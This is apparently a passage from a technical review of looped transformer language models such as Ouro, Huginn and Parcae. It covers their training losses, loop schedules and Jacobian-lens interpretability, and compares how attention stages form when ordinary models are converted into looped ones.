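At the end of each loop, a small learned function called an exit gate gives the probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there, provided the model has not stopped earlier. The probability of stopping after the first loop is $p(1)=\lambda_1$, after the second $p(2)=(1-\lambda_1)\lambda_2$, and so on, with the last loop taking whatever remains. Gate values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, for example, give exit probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. With $\ell^{(t)}$ for the loss of the prediction made after loop $t$, the training loss for one token is

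$$\sum_{t=1}^{4} p(t)\,\ell^{(t)} \;-\; \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{t=1}^{4} p(t)\log p(t).$$

The sum is the average loss over the loops, weighted by the exit probabilities. The entropy $H(p)$ is largest when all the loops have equal probability, so subtracting it lowers the training loss when the gate spreads probability more evenly. Without this term, the gate would shift probability towards the last loop, which usually predicts best. The last loop would then receive more training and improve further, and the gate would shift still more probability to it, until the model trained only on its final prediction. Zhu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 at first and to 0.05 later.

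With one loop, Ouro 1.4B is an ordinary 24-layer model with token embeddings and an output layer, and the loss term $p(1)\,\ell^{(1)}$ trains it as one. This may help explain why the first loop's mixing profile is closer to Llama's than the later loops' profiles are.

The first loop's weight depends on the gate. If the gate spread its probability evenly over four loops, that weight would be 25%. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid measured average exit probabilities of 3%, 14%, 34% and 49% for the four loops of the finished 2.6-billion-parameter model. The weights may have been different during most of the training, because a later stage, described by Zhu and colleagues, adjusted only the gate.

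*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) finds that Ouro's tokens mostly exit after loop 2 or 3, depending on the stopping threshold, and that neighbouring tokens tend to exit together. It attributes this to the entropy term, which spreads each token's exit probability across the loops separately and so keeps the gate from sending easy tokens out after one loop and hard ones after four. This limits how much computation early exit can save, but it also means that nearly every token trains several loops to end in a usable prediction, so the training pressure is more uniform across loops.

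These recipes are more alike than they look. Averaged over many draws, a random number of loops gives the loss

$$\sum_{t} P(T=t)\,\ell^{(t)},$$

which has the same form as Ouro's loss without the entropy term. A random schedule is, on average, a per-loop loss whose weights the developers fix in advance. The table compares the weights, calculated from the published formulas for Parcae and Huginn and taken from Wang and Reid's measurements for Ouro.

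| Model | Loops in training | Weight on the first loop's prediction | Weight on the first four loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 2.6B | 8, then 4 | 3% in the finished model | 100% |
| Parcae | Random, mean 8 | 0.27% | 10% |
| Huginn | Random, mean 32 | About 0.001% | About 0.1% |

The resemblance is only partial. Parcae and Huginn have a coda between the recurrent block and the output layer, so their losses require a state that the coda can read at the end of a loop, whereas Ouro's loss requires one that the output layer can read directly. Truncated backpropagation also stops the error partway back through the loops, so early loops in a long run get less correction than the formula implies.

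### Changing the schedule within one design

Parcae models with 140 million parameters, trained by Prairie and colleagues, suggest that even a weight of 0.27% can matter. When all the sequences in a small batch shared one randomly drawn number of loops, the model was useless with a single loop, with a perplexity of about 8,000. Drawing a number for each sequence separately reduced the single-loop perplexity to about 29. With eight loops, the two versions were almost equally good. In a larger model, drawing separately reduced the single-loop perplexity from 168 to 18.

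Training can draw the number of loops separately for each sequence or once for a whole batch. Both methods give the same expected share of single-loop sequences, so that share alone does not determine what one loop can do. Drawing the number for each sequence mixes short and long runs within a batch, so most weight updates reflect both. With one number for the whole batch, many updates include no short runs. Prairie and colleagues also found that the mixed batches reduced sudden spikes in the loss and made the state settle more reliably.

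After one loop, even the better version, in which Prairie and colleagues added a normalisation step after the prelude, performed worse than an ordinary transformer of the same size. Its perplexity was about 27, against 21.5 for the ordinary transformer and 19.1 for the looped model with eight loops. A single loop produces reasonable predictions, but some of the useful computation evidently happens in later loops.

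The mean number of loops affects how much. Prairie and colleagues trained models with means from 2 to 12 on the same amount of data and tested them with up to 24 loops. The loss of each model fell towards a floor, and the gap that remained after $T$ loops was approximately

$$Z\,e^{-zT/\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean number of loops in training and $Z$ and $z$ are fitted constants. By this formula, a model trained with a mean of 12 needs three times as many loops to close the same share of the gap as a model trained with a mean of 4. Each of its loops contributes less. The schedule thus decides how thinly a model spreads its improvements over the loops, even though the number of layers in each loop stays the same.

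The number of loops the error is traced back through also matters. With a mean of 20 loops, tracing the error through 12 loops instead of 4 lowered the loss from 2.500 to 2.474. In another set of runs that always traced it through four loops, raising the mean from 8 to 32 brought no improvement, so running more loops in training does not by itself teach a model to use them.

Prairie and colleagues measured loss and test scores in these comparisons, not attention. A loop that improves the prediction only slightly could still go through every stage, so the results do not show whether the schedule affects the stages. But their models would be a good way to find out. As the mean number of loops rises from 2 to 12, the share of single-loop examples falls from 27% to 0.007%. If those examples are what makes each loop resemble an ordinary model, the resemblance should weaken sharply across these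 models. If it stays the same, something else must produce it.

A comparable test of the loss would train models with Ouro's formula at several values of $\beta$. With $\beta$ at zero, the gate should collapse onto the last loop, leaving a final-only loss, while a very large $\beta$ would make all the loops count almost equally. The models would share a design and a fixed number of loops, and would differ mainly in how much their early loops have to predict. In a model with a fixed number of loops and a final-only loss, neither the schedule nor the loss would encourage prediction after a single loop.

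Evidence comparing fixed and random numbers of loops is harder to interpret. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* finds that looped models' performance typically peaks at one number of loops and drops sharply beyond it, while Parcae's levels off near the mean number it was trained with. Either Parcae's random schedule or its constrained injection could explain this difference. Ouro 1.4B's performance also peaks, at four loops, although the model was trained with eight for the first 3 trillion tokens. The long training with four loops apparently erased whatever ability it had to use the other four.

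### Following a concept with the Jacobian lens

Wang and Reid looked for the effects of these recipes inside Ouro 2.6B and Huginn, and compared both with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer model. Zhu and colleagues duplicated Ouro 2.6B's original 24 layers partway through training, so its four loops over 48 layers make 192 virtual layers. Huginn ran for 16 loops, which make 68 virtual layers.

Their instrument is the Jacobian lens. It uses the Jacobian between the states at two virtual layers, which shows how a tiny change in the earlier state would affect the later one. The lens averages this matrix over many texts, in this case 1,000 passages from Wikipedia articles, and uses the average to translate the earlier state before applying the output layer:

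$$J = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{later}}}{\partial h_{\text{earlier}}}, \qquad \text{logits} = W_U\,n(J\,h_{\text{earlier}}).$$

The logit lens skips this translation, which amounts to setting $J$ to the identity matrix. The Jacobian lens can therefore find words in states that are not yet in the output layer's format. It also assigns each word a direction in the state, so researchers can swap one concept for another and see whether the answer changes. Its main weakness is that it averages over texts. If a change in the state has different effects in different texts, the effects cancel and the lens misses information that is present.

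The loops can make progress on a problem even if each one goes through the same stages. When Ouro is given the riddle "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the middle layers of the first loop contain only words close to the text, such as "boots" and "shoe". "Italy" appears in the middle layers of the second loop and remains in the third and fourth. For an easy question about the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" is already the top prediction after one loop. For 47 + 38, the middle layers settle on the answer only in the fourth loop.

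By the end of each loop, the state has changed into a token-like form. Ouro's output layer, applied directly to these states, gives the actual next token as its top choice 64 to 71% of the time, compared with 1 to 7% in the middle of a loop. The next loop then converts the state back to its mid-loop form, as Blayney and colleagues had suggested. "Italy" is readable in the middle of both loop 2 and loop 3, but it is lost when the lens is used to translate the state of loop 2 into that of loop 3. Qwen keeps the concept over a similar number of layers.

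Wang and Reid write that the boundary between loops destroys the content and the next loop derives it again. "Destroys" is too strong if it means the information is gone. Ouro doesn't receive the input again, so everything loop 3 uses to find "Italy" must have crossed the boundary in the states of some tokens. The result shows that no single average translation carries the concept across, as we would expect if each loop re-encodes the state in a way that depends on the text.

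Ouro changes many of its predictions in later loops, even though their average entropy hardly falls from loop to loop. On Wikipedia text, the top prediction after the first loop matches the final one for about 60% of tokens, and after the third loop for 92%. The 60% agreement also suggests that the first loop works as a fairly complete model, as its own term in the loss would encourage.

Huginn preserves content differently. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" is readable from the second or third loop to the last. Wang and Reid needed several lenses to follow it, because each lens can read it only in the one or two loops before the point that lens translates to. They then altered the injected input to find out what preserves the answer.

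Removing the injection from loop 8 onwards made the correct answer's median rank fall from 11 to 2,749 within a single loop, and it soon reached chance level. This could be partly because the input was unlike any in training. A second intervention avoided that problem by replacing the injected input with that of a prompt that differed by one word. The final answer switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 cases, even when the replacement began at loop 12 of 16. Huginn evidently recomputes the answer from the input in every loop rather than storing it in its state, and traces of an old input fade within about two loops. Its injection matrix shrinks the old state, which would help to produce this behaviour whatever the loop schedule.

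### Edits that later loops undo

If each loop of Ouro rebuilds its content, later loops should undo a change made in only one loop. Wang and Reid tested this by swapping a concept the answer depended on. For example, replacing Italy with Japan in the riddle should change the answer to the yen. They counted an edit as successful if the model gave the answer implied by the new concept. The table shows the number of successful edits in Ouro, out of 192 trials overall and 48 per category. No edits succeeded in the fourth category, numbers.

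| Loops edited | All trials | Countries | Months | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 73 (38%) | 33 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 only | 40 (21%) | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 only | 48 (25%) | 30 | 12 | 6 |

Editing loop 3 alone worked in 29% of trials. Holding the edit through all the remaining loops was about as effective as editing Qwen's middle layers, which worked in 42%. In the failed trials where only loop 2 was edited, later loops undid the edit. The new answer typically ranked 7th at the end of loop 2 but had fallen to 44th by the end of loop 4, and the original answer had returned to first place. Edits to loop 4, the last loop, failed because the original answer was already in first place by then and the edit could not displace it.

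However, rebuilding seems to restore some kinds of content more reliably than others. For countries, editing loop 2 alone worked almost as well as editing all three loops, so nearly all of the overall difference comes from months and animals. Wang and Reid suggest that countries are easier to edit because their directions in the state are better separated. This fits months, whose directions overlap much more, but not animals, which are nearly as well separated as countries and still depend heavily on the later loops.

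The later loops can replace a single missing concept from what remains, but they can't replace most of what the lens can detect. Removing the direction of one relevant concept in loop 2 left all 42 previously correct answers intact, but removing the ten directions that best described the state left only 6.

In Huginn, editing only the last few loops had exactly the same effect as holding the edit over a longer stretch, as we would expect if the influence of earlier states fades quickly. Only 13% of the edits succeeded, partly because Huginn is worse at the task: it answered 44% of the unedited questions correctly.

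Wang and Reid attribute another difference to the per-loop loss. They added a concept unrelated to the text and tested whether the model could name it. Ouro's top answer was the added concept in 31% of cases. In Huginn, none of 97 concepts reached the top 100 words. But Huginn did best on a related task, in which Wang and Reid replaced a word the model was about to produce. It reported the replacement in 98% of trials, compared with 80% for Ouro and 69% for Qwen.

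In their interpretation, training the output layer on every loop lets new content reach the output as a word. Input injection could also explain the difference, because the added concept is absent from Huginn's input and recomputing the state from that input would remove it. Ouro has no input injection. Qwen has none either, yet it also failed to report added concepts, which favours the per-loop loss as the explanation. This evidence is weak, though, because Qwen is an ordinary model ten times the size of Ouro and was trained on other data.

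Wang and Reid acknowledge as a limitation that they tested one trained model from each family. Ouro and Huginn differ in loss, injection, size, layout and training data, and any of these could contribute to the differences the lens shows.

They also repeated the whole analysis on a version of Ouro 2.6B that Zhu and colleagues had fine-tuned on about 8.3 million examples, mostly of mathematics and programming. The results hardly changed. Edits succeeded in 35% of trials when held over the remaining loops and 17% when limited to loop 2, and the model again named 31% of the added concepts. Ouro's behavior therefore persists through considerable further training. But the fine-tuned model inherits the effects of the original's per-loop loss and missing injection, so the repetition cannot show which of them caused that behavior.

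### Does a random number of loops act as a weak per-loop loss?

Huginn's loss applies only to the final output, but when its output layer is applied directly to the state, the top choice is the model's actual next token at 15 to 25% of positions throughout the loops. In the middle layers of Qwen, the figure never exceeds 9%. Wang and Reid propose that this results from the random schedule, which ends some training runs early and others late and so requires usable predictions from states at many depths, much as Ouro's loss does explicitly. They call this mechanism plausible and did not test it.

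The sum over loops shown earlier supports the idea in principle, since a random schedule and a per-loop loss have the same form on average. The idea is less convincing for Huginn's early loops, because only about 0.1% of the loss falls on the first four, yet Wang and Reid find that readability has already levelled off by the third.

Convergence is a simpler explanation for that. Huginn's state soon stops changing much from loop to loop, so if the output layer can partly read the state at loop 30, it can partly read a similar state at loop 5. A model trained with exactly 32 loops every time might have equally readable states if they settled as quickly. Training one Huginn-like model with a fixed number of loops and another with a random number would separate the effect of the schedule from that of convergence.

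Huginn's training never applies the output layer directly to a state inside the loop, so any pressure to make those states readable has to pass through the coda's two layers. On arithmetic problems, Lu and colleagues' logit-lens readings were usually worst after the block's fourth layer, whose output goes to the coda. Wang and Reid, using chat prompts and a different score, find that readability peaks after that same layer. Until someone reconciles these results, direct readability is uncertain evidence of how the loss has shaped each loop.

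If the idea is right, it applies more strongly to Parcae, where 10% of the loss falls on the first four loops. Training with a random schedule instead of a per-loop loss would also still encourage the model to finish a prediction in each loop, though more weakly and mostly in later loops.

### Pushing an ordinary model towards loops

Training can also make a model with separate layers behave more like a looped one. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) does this with regularisation, an extra term in the loss that favours similar weights in successive groups of layers without forcing them to be identical.

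Their motive was performance on reasoning tasks. They trained 4-layer models looped up to 12 times and compared them with ordinary models of the same total depth. In both kinds of model, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the depth $D$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha\log D + \beta,$$

where $\alpha$ measures the benefit of extra depth (and $\beta$ is a constant unrelated to the one in Ouro's loss). On a group of simple reasoning tasks, $\alpha$ was 1.19 times as large for looping as for adding separate layers. An ordinary model that became more loop-like might therefore gain some of this advantage while keeping the flexibility of separate weights.

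This method is useful for studying the stages because its strength can vary continuously. With no regularisation, the model is an ordinary one, with a single sequence of stages from the first layer to the last. If the regularisation were strong enough to make the groups identical, the model would be a looped one without input injection. The prediction loss would still apply only to the final output, so nothing would train the early groups to predict by themselves. Measuring mixing scores at several strengths would show whether the single sequence splits into repeated ones as the weights become more similar, and whether that happens gradually or all at once.

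## Do stages appear when training does nothing to favour them?

Blayney and colleagues trained small looped models in which only the last loop had to lead to a usable prediction. Attention still fell into stages inside each loop, resembling those of an ordinary model trained with the same setup. The stages therefore don't seem to require a loss on every loop or training examples that use a single loop. But the models are very small, and all of them learned to predict text, so we can't conclude from this result that the looped architecture produces stages by itself.

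### What the training left out

A looped model might develop stages because it started from an ordinary model's weights, because some training examples ran only one loop, or because the loss was applied to every loop's output. Blayney and colleagues removed all three influences by starting from random weights, running exactly four loops on every example, and applying the usual next-token loss only to the final output. Parcae nearly meets these conditions, but its schedule includes a few single-loop examples.

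They adapted their code from nanochat, from which Parcae also takes some features. The residual stream has 512 dimensions, each layer has four attention heads of 128 dimensions, and training uses 3.7 billion tokens. The layers normalise only the inputs to attention and the MLP. The developers of Huginn and Ouro had reported stability problems with this arrangement, but it caused none here, probably because the models are so small. The main models each have a two-layer prelude, a two-layer coda and no input injection. The recurrent block has 4, 8 or 12 layers, and the feedforward control has 12 layers in all.

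| Model | Stored layers | Virtual layers | Share of stored layers that loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer block | 8 | 20 | 50% |
| 8-layer block | 12 | 36 | 67% |
| 12-layer block | 16 | 52 | 75% |
| Feedforward control | 12 | 12 | 0% |

This setup does not require every loop to do the same work. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained a two-layer block to follow an eight-step path through a graph, under the same two restrictions of a fixed number of loops and a loss on the final answer only. With eight loops, the model's readable prediction moved about one step per loop on some paths and about two on others. With only six loops for the eight steps, its speed varied along the path. A language model trained this way could likewise have spread one sequence of stages over all four loops.

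### What formed inside each loop

Blayney and colleagues found distinct mixing stages in every loop at all three block sizes, with mixing scores that rose and fell much as the control's did. They conclude that the division of labour "may not purely be a training artifact" and may be an efficient strategy that models learn even with shared weights.

Part of the resemblance comes from layers that never loop. In the smallest model, the prelude covers the first quarter of the profile and the coda the last quarter. If the stage boundaries fell at 20% and 85% of the depth, as they roughly do in ordinary models, the opening and closing stages would lie outside the recurrent block, and the loops would repeat only the middle stage. With the same boundaries, the largest model's 12-layer block would contain about one layer of mixing and less than half a layer of refinement. The boundaries differ between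 models and may not apply to these, but the 12-layer block is the most informative of the three.

The final-only loss also influences the earlier loops indirectly. In loop 1, the first layer of the block must use the prelude's output, and in loop 4, the last layer must produce a state that the coda can turn into a prediction. Each layer has the same weights in every loop, so every loop will tend to begin like the first and end like the last, unless the model learns to tell the loops apart by their incoming states, as the graph models evidently did. This could produce repeated stages without any loss on the early loops, and the cause would then be the shared weights combined with the prediction task.

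The later passes probably contribute substantially to the result. Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, trained models of 46 to 110 million parameters with a loss on the final pass only and a learned gate, between 0 and 1, that scales what each repeated pass adds. When the number of passes varied from 1 to 6, the gates fell to between 0.1 and 0.5, so the first pass contributed most of the result and the others made small corrections. When it varied from 2 to 4, the gates stayed between 0.6 and 0.9. When it was fixed at two, the gates in the deeper layers rose to about 1.

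By analogy, training with exactly four loops should keep all four strong. The analogy is imperfect because Kolokolov repeats each layer several times before moving to the next, instead of repeating a whole block. Single-pass examples may also have much less effect in Parcae, where they made up 0.27% of the training, compared with a sixth in Kolokolov's when the range started at 1.

### Injecting the input, and removing the outer layers

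Blayney and colleagues also trained models of all three sizes with input injection, and others without a prelude and coda. The main version, which has a prelude and a coda but no injection, matched the control most closely. With injection, the last loop matched the control more closely, but the earlier loops less closely.

Part of the apparent benefit of the prelude and coda may come from how the comparison is made. They are ordinary layers that run once, and they supply between a quarter and half of each profile. Without them, the whole profile comes from looped layers, which must also take in token embeddings and prepare the output. Ouro also has no prelude or coda, and it too matches its control only moderately.

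The effect of injection is harder to reconcile with the larger models. Parcae 770M and Retrofitted Llama both receive the input again in every loop, but the mixing profiles of their early loops closely match those of their controls.

The loop schedule may explain the difference. The small models make predictions only after the fourth loop. If that loop receives the input afresh, it can work much like an ordinary model, and the earlier loops can do some other kind of preparation. Parcae and Retrofitted Llama were trained with varying numbers of loops, which meant that many loops had to be able to serve as the last one. If this explanation is right, the early loops of the larger models look like an ordinary model because the number of loops varied in training, a choice that the experiment removed. The main result would then hold only for models without injection.

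But the larger models also reach a fixed point quickly, while a small model that stops after four loops may only just have reached its settled pattern by the last loop. Running the small injected models for 16 loops would test this. The difference could also be smaller than it looks, because layers that run only once make up most of the profile in both larger models and could hide a poor match in the early loops.

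Training the small injected models with a random number of loops, from two to six, could test the schedule separately. The models would then never have to produce an output after only one loop, but any later loop might be the last. If the early loops came to resemble the control, the cause would be the varying endpoint rather than the single-loop examples.

A looped model that more closely matches an ordinary model isn't necessarily better. Huang and colleagues added injection to a middle-looped model with 730 million parameters, and its scores rose on seven of ten benchmarks. It gained 6.6 points on the varied reasoning tasks of BBH-CoT and 5.5 on the coding test HumanEval+, but lost 3.6 on MATH500. Their two versions differ only in injection, so comparing them would be a good way to test whether injection weakens the stages at a larger scale.

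### How much can such small runs show?

At a width of 512, a standard layer has about 3 million weights, so the looped models have roughly 25 to 50 million parameters outside the token embeddings. They trained on 3.7 billion tokens, and Ouro 1.4B trained on about 2,000 times as many. The short training may matter less than the small size, because attention patterns form early. *$S^3$* (2026) tracks attention entropy in the ordinary model Pythia 1.4B, using the same texts throughout its training. Entropy falls only during about the first 2% of training, or some 6 billion tokens. The looped models' training was therefore about long enough for attention patterns to form, although the patterns might still have been changing when it ended.

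Blayney and colleagues give no correlations for these models, so the claim of resemblance depends on comparing curves by eye. They also don't report repeating the runs with other random seeds, although they did for their untrained models. Stages appeared at three block sizes, so the main result is less likely to be due to chance. Chance could more easily explain the differences between the variants, because a single unusual run could make one design look closer to the control than another.

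Other small looped models show why training runs should be repeated with different seeds. *Inside the Loop* also trains each model with a fixed number of loops. For each number of loops tried, the logit lens could follow every step of the calculation in only one seed. Kolokolov repeated four of the main runs with a second seed. Within the range of passes used in training, the losses agreed to within 0.003 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss). But when the model trained on exactly two passes ran for six, the loss rose by about half a nat with one seed and a full nat with the other. Models trained with different seeds can therefore predict text equally well but differ in how they reach the prediction or in what happens when they run for longer.

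The control also matches only one of the three looped models, the one with the 8-layer block, since both have 12 stored layers. Ordinary models with 8 and 16 layers would be fairer comparisons for the other two. An ordinary model with 36 layers would also show how a stack as deep as 36 virtual layers is organised when its layers don't have to share weights.

A more basic limitation is that the measurements describe only attention. Blayney and colleagues refer to "mixing and refinement phases", but they report no linear-probe or logit-lens accuracies for these models, and a mixing score does not measure which tokens a head attends to.

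The same layers can reach a different result when they attend to different tokens, even if their attention is spread just as widely. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro 2.6B to follow a letter as it passes from person to person, then trained a linear map that adjusts the state before each later loop. On questions asking for eight transfers, the model answered none of 256 correctly without the map and 251 with it. It answered 248 correctly when they kept the value vectors from the unadjusted run but gave 16 selected heads in the last loop the attention patterns from the adjusted run.

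A better test would show what the layers at each depth can do. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) describes such a test on Ouro 1.4B, which used small trained corrections to a single layer. The score, called reach, counts lines of the test problem. When the correction acted only in the last of four loops, reach was 21.6 with the correction at layer 6 and 2.6 with it at layer 20, compared with 2.5 without any correction. A correction at layer 20 helped if it acted in every loop, because the next loop's middle layers could then use it. In each loop, Ouro's middle layers evidently do work that its late layers cannot. Ouro was trained with a loss on every loop, so the small models would need their own version of this test.

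No one appears to have published a replication of the experiment. *Byte Language Models* (2026) describes a looped model trained under the same restrictions. It runs the whole stack four times and makes one prediction after the last pass. Measuring its mixing scores would replicate the variant of the experiment without a prelude and coda. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports attention entropy in a model that applies five shared layers six times. The average falls from 3.00 nats in the first loop to 2.77 in the fourth, then rises to 2.82. Such a small change is weak evidence against a single sequence of stages spread over all six loops, but an average over a whole loop cannot show whether stages repeat within it.

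### The training that remained

The small models were still trained to predict the next token in text. The experiment can therefore show that particular training choices are unnecessary for the stages to appear, but not that training itself is unnecessary. We would need to find the stages in untrained networks, or in networks trained for quite different purposes, before crediting the architecture alone.

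Untrained networks don't seem to have stages. *Value Residual Learning* (2024) examines an ordinary model of 468 million parameters with random weights. The tokens' states grow more alike with depth, but attention doesn't concentrate on a few tokens as it does in trained models. We would expect attention to stay spread out, because random weights are unlikely to make a head attend to any one token much more than the others.

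Attention sinks also appear during training. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) tracks a model with the Pythia 410M architecture and finds that attention to the first token rises sharply in the middle and late layers as the model learns. It stays much lower throughout in a version with gated attention, so the architecture affects which pattern a model learns.

*Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) makes a stronger claim about the architecture's role. It measures attention entropy in three open models on 11 tasks and finds the same three phases in each model. Entropy drops sharply in the early layers, rises gradually and then declines in the middle layers, and rises again near the end before a final fall. The paper calls attention entropy an "intrinsic architectural characteristic" because the pattern hardly depends on the task. But all three models had already learned to predict text,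 and a new task at test time changes only their input, not what they learned. The agreement across tasks therefore cannot show whether the architecture or the training produces the phases.

Evidence from other training objectives is scarce. Wu and colleagues trained graph models on a task unlike ordinary text prediction, but the models' two-layer block leaves little room for three stages. They found that adding a loss at intermediate steps changed what they could later steer the models to compute. So where the loss is applied can change what a looped model learns to do, even if the broad pattern of attention remains without a loss on every loop.

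### Why would a model form stages at all?

One possible reason stages appear is that a language model's input and output are both tokens, so its early layers have to assemble words and its late layers have to score the vocabulary. This would explain why the early and late layers of an ordinary model differ, and why Ouro's later loops begin by converting a token-like state back into a more useful form.

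The demands of input and output explain the middle layers less well, since those layers could use attention in many different ways while the ends stayed the same. These demands also give little reason for a looped block to repeat the opening and closing stages if a prelude and coda already handle them. The small models offer a way to test this. If the 12-layer block goes through a full sequence of stages on its own, even when the profile excludes the outer layers, the demands of input and output can't be the whole explanation.

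Another explanation is that stages protect a deep model from too much mixing, an idea Blayney and colleagues attribute to Barbero and colleagues (2025) and to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. Attention averages information over tokens, so repeated attention can make their states more alike. If each layer moved every token a tenth of the way towards the average, 28% of the original differences would remain after 12 layers, but only 0.4% after 52. A model avoids much of this loss if it mixes early and most of its heads then attend to an uninformative first token. The random network in *Value Residual Learning* fits this explanation, because its tokens become alike and it has no concentrated attention to prevent it.

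Blayney and colleagues argue that looped models are evidence against this explanation. These models form the same stages as ordinary ones but perform better with more loops, so extra depth does not seem to harm them. But extra depth might be harmless precisely because the stages limit the mixing. To test this possibility, researchers would have to prevent the stages from forming and see whether more loops then made the model worse.

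The improvement also has limits. Ouro gets worse after four loops. The models of Ekbote and colleagues can start to get worse after enough loops, and this tends to happen sooner in those trained on less data per parameter. Something other than too much mixing could cause these declines, but they make it harder to argue that depth does no harm.

Huginn is better evidence against the need for such protection. It runs 132 virtual layers at its usual 32 loops, benefits from many of them, and has no ordinary stages. However, it receives the input again in every loop, which could restore differences between tokens that mixing had removed. If so, injecting the input should reduce the need for stages in other models too. That prediction fits the early loops of the small models with injection, but not their last loop or the close matches in Parcae and Retrofitted Llama.

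The gated models in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* have much weaker sinks than the ungated model, but linear probes predict the next token about as well from their layers as from the ungated model's. This suggests that a model can limit mixing with gates instead of sinks.

Blayney and colleagues favour the idea that stages are an efficient way to compute. A layer can determine what "bank" means only after attention has brought in the surrounding words, and it makes sense to form a prediction after that. In a looped model, each loop could gather context again from states that the previous loop had improved. The appearance of stages without special encouragement supports this idea, but training can also favour a pattern because it is easy to learn. To show that stages are efficient, researchers would have to find that models with stages predict better than similar models without them,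 using the same amount of computation.

A comparison of two ways to loop offers indirect evidence. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, argue against looping a whole stack because layers at different depths have different roles. In a 48-layer model looped twice, the third layer runs at depths 3 and 51, where they expect it to face different demands. They run each layer twice in a row instead. In a 6-billion-parameter model, this method started slightly behind whole-stack looping but overtook it after about 1.2 trillion training tokens.

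Repeated stages partly answer the objection, since the third layer could do early-stage work at both depths. But if repeating the stages were a major source of looping's benefit, whole-stack looping should have kept its lead. Gao and colleagues compared average benchmark scores, so both of their models may repeat some stages, or neither may. Mixing scores for the two versions would show whether running each layer twice in a row produces a single, slower sequence of stages.

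Training the small models to classify whole texts instead of to predict tokens would help distinguish between the explanations. If the need to output tokens produces the closing stage, that stage should disappear. The middle stage should remain if it prevents too much mixing in a deep stack, because the stack would be just as deep.

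## What happens to the stages when an ordinary model is converted into a looped one?

An ordinary model appears to keep its stages when it is converted into a looped one. Blayney and colleagues found that Retrofitted Llama has much the same attention profile as the model it came from. Its prelude and coda handle the opening and closing stages, and the loop repeats the middle ones. Looping therefore doesn't necessarily destroy existing stages. This result doesn't show whether looping would produce stages, because the original model already had them.

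### Cutting a stack into three parts

Because all the layers share one residual stream, a block from the middle of a trained model can take its own output as input, but it needs further training to make good use of that input. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted three ordinary models with about a billion parameters each. They kept the first four layers as the prelude, dropped the next few, and divided the rest between the recurrent block and the coda. In the table, layer numbers start at 1 and parameter counts exclude the token embeddings.

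| Base model | Prelude | Dropped | Recurrent block | Coda | Parameters kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B (22 layers) | 1–4 | 5–10 | 11–18 | 19–22 | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) | 1–4 | 5–6 | 7–12 | 13–16 | 87.5% |
| OLMo-2 1B (16 layers) | 1–4 | 5–6 | 7–12 | 13–16 | 87.5% |

McLeish and colleagues found this arrangement by testing different selections of layers from Llama. Using early layers for the prelude and later layers for the block and coda gave the lowest training loss. On TinyLlama, their selection also did better than ShortGPT, a pruning method that drops the layers with the least effect. Keeping all 22 layers, with seven each in the prelude and coda, brought a negligible gain despite the extra computation.

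The conversion adds only one new part, the injection adapter, a learned matrix that combines the prelude's output with the previous loop's state before each pass through the block. An adapter that adds the two vectors instead gave a higher training loss but about the same benchmark accuracy.

Conversion damages the model because it removes layers and adds an untrained adapter. To repair the damage, McLeish and colleagues trained one converted TinyLlama on 26 billion tokens of educational web text, then on another 26 billion tokens that mixed such text with instruction data. The looped model scored 37.7% on ARC-Challenge with the first, "healing" phase and 32.7% without it. The same extra training raised the unlooped TinyLlama's score only from 35.2% to 36.5%, so most of the looped model's gain seems to come from repairing the damage.

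### Raising the number of loops during training

McLeish and colleagues follow Huginn's recipe of drawing a random number of loops around a mean and tracing the error back through at most the last eight. A mean of 32 makes training slow, so they raise the mean gradually. If $N$ is the final mean and the increase lasts $S$ training steps, the mean at step $s$ follows one of two curricula:

$$\text{linear: } \left\lceil N\,\frac{s}{S}\right\rceil, \qquad \text{1-sqrt: } \left\lceil N\left(1-\sqrt{1-\frac{s}{S}}\right)\right\rceil .$$

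The brackets round up to a whole number. Halfway through an increase to 32 loops, the linear curriculum has reached 16 and the 1-sqrt curriculum only 10. The 1-sqrt curriculum uses less compute because most of its increase comes late. On TinyLlama, the two curricula gave about the same accuracy for the compute used. In their main experiments, McLeish and colleagues use the 1-sqrt curriculum for the first 75% of training and hold the mean at $N$ for the rest.

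Their formula for training compute makes it possible to estimate the saving. The number of operations per token is roughly

$$6N_1 + 2N_2,$$

where $N_1$ counts the parameters that the error passes back through and $N_2$ those that only run forward, with each parameter counted once for every time the model uses it. In the TinyLlama conversion, the block has 352 million parameters, and the prelude and coda together have the same number. With 32 loops, the error passes through eight runs of the block plus the prelude and coda, and another 24 runs go forward only. The cost is therefore 6 × 9 + 2 × 24, or 102 units of 352 million operations. Averaged over the main experiments' curriculum, it falls to about 66 units, a saving of roughly 35%.

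Using less compute doesn't seem to harm the model. A smaller Llama conversion had two layers in the prelude, four in the looped block and two in the coda. Training it with a linear curriculum gave a slightly lower validation loss after the same number of steps, and a much lower loss for the same compute.

### Does the converted model do better at mathematics?

McLeish and colleagues trained looped and unlooped versions of each model on the same roughly 50 billion tokens of mathematical web text. The table shows their accuracy in percent. All the looped models used 32 loops at test time.

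| Base model and test | Before this training | Unlooped | Looped, mean of 4 | Looped, mean of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, GSM8K | 1.6 | 26.6 | 37.9 | 45.0 |
| TinyLlama, MATH | 2.3 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 27.1 |
| OLMo-2, GSM8K | 3.6 | 35.3 | 40.6 | 51.6 |
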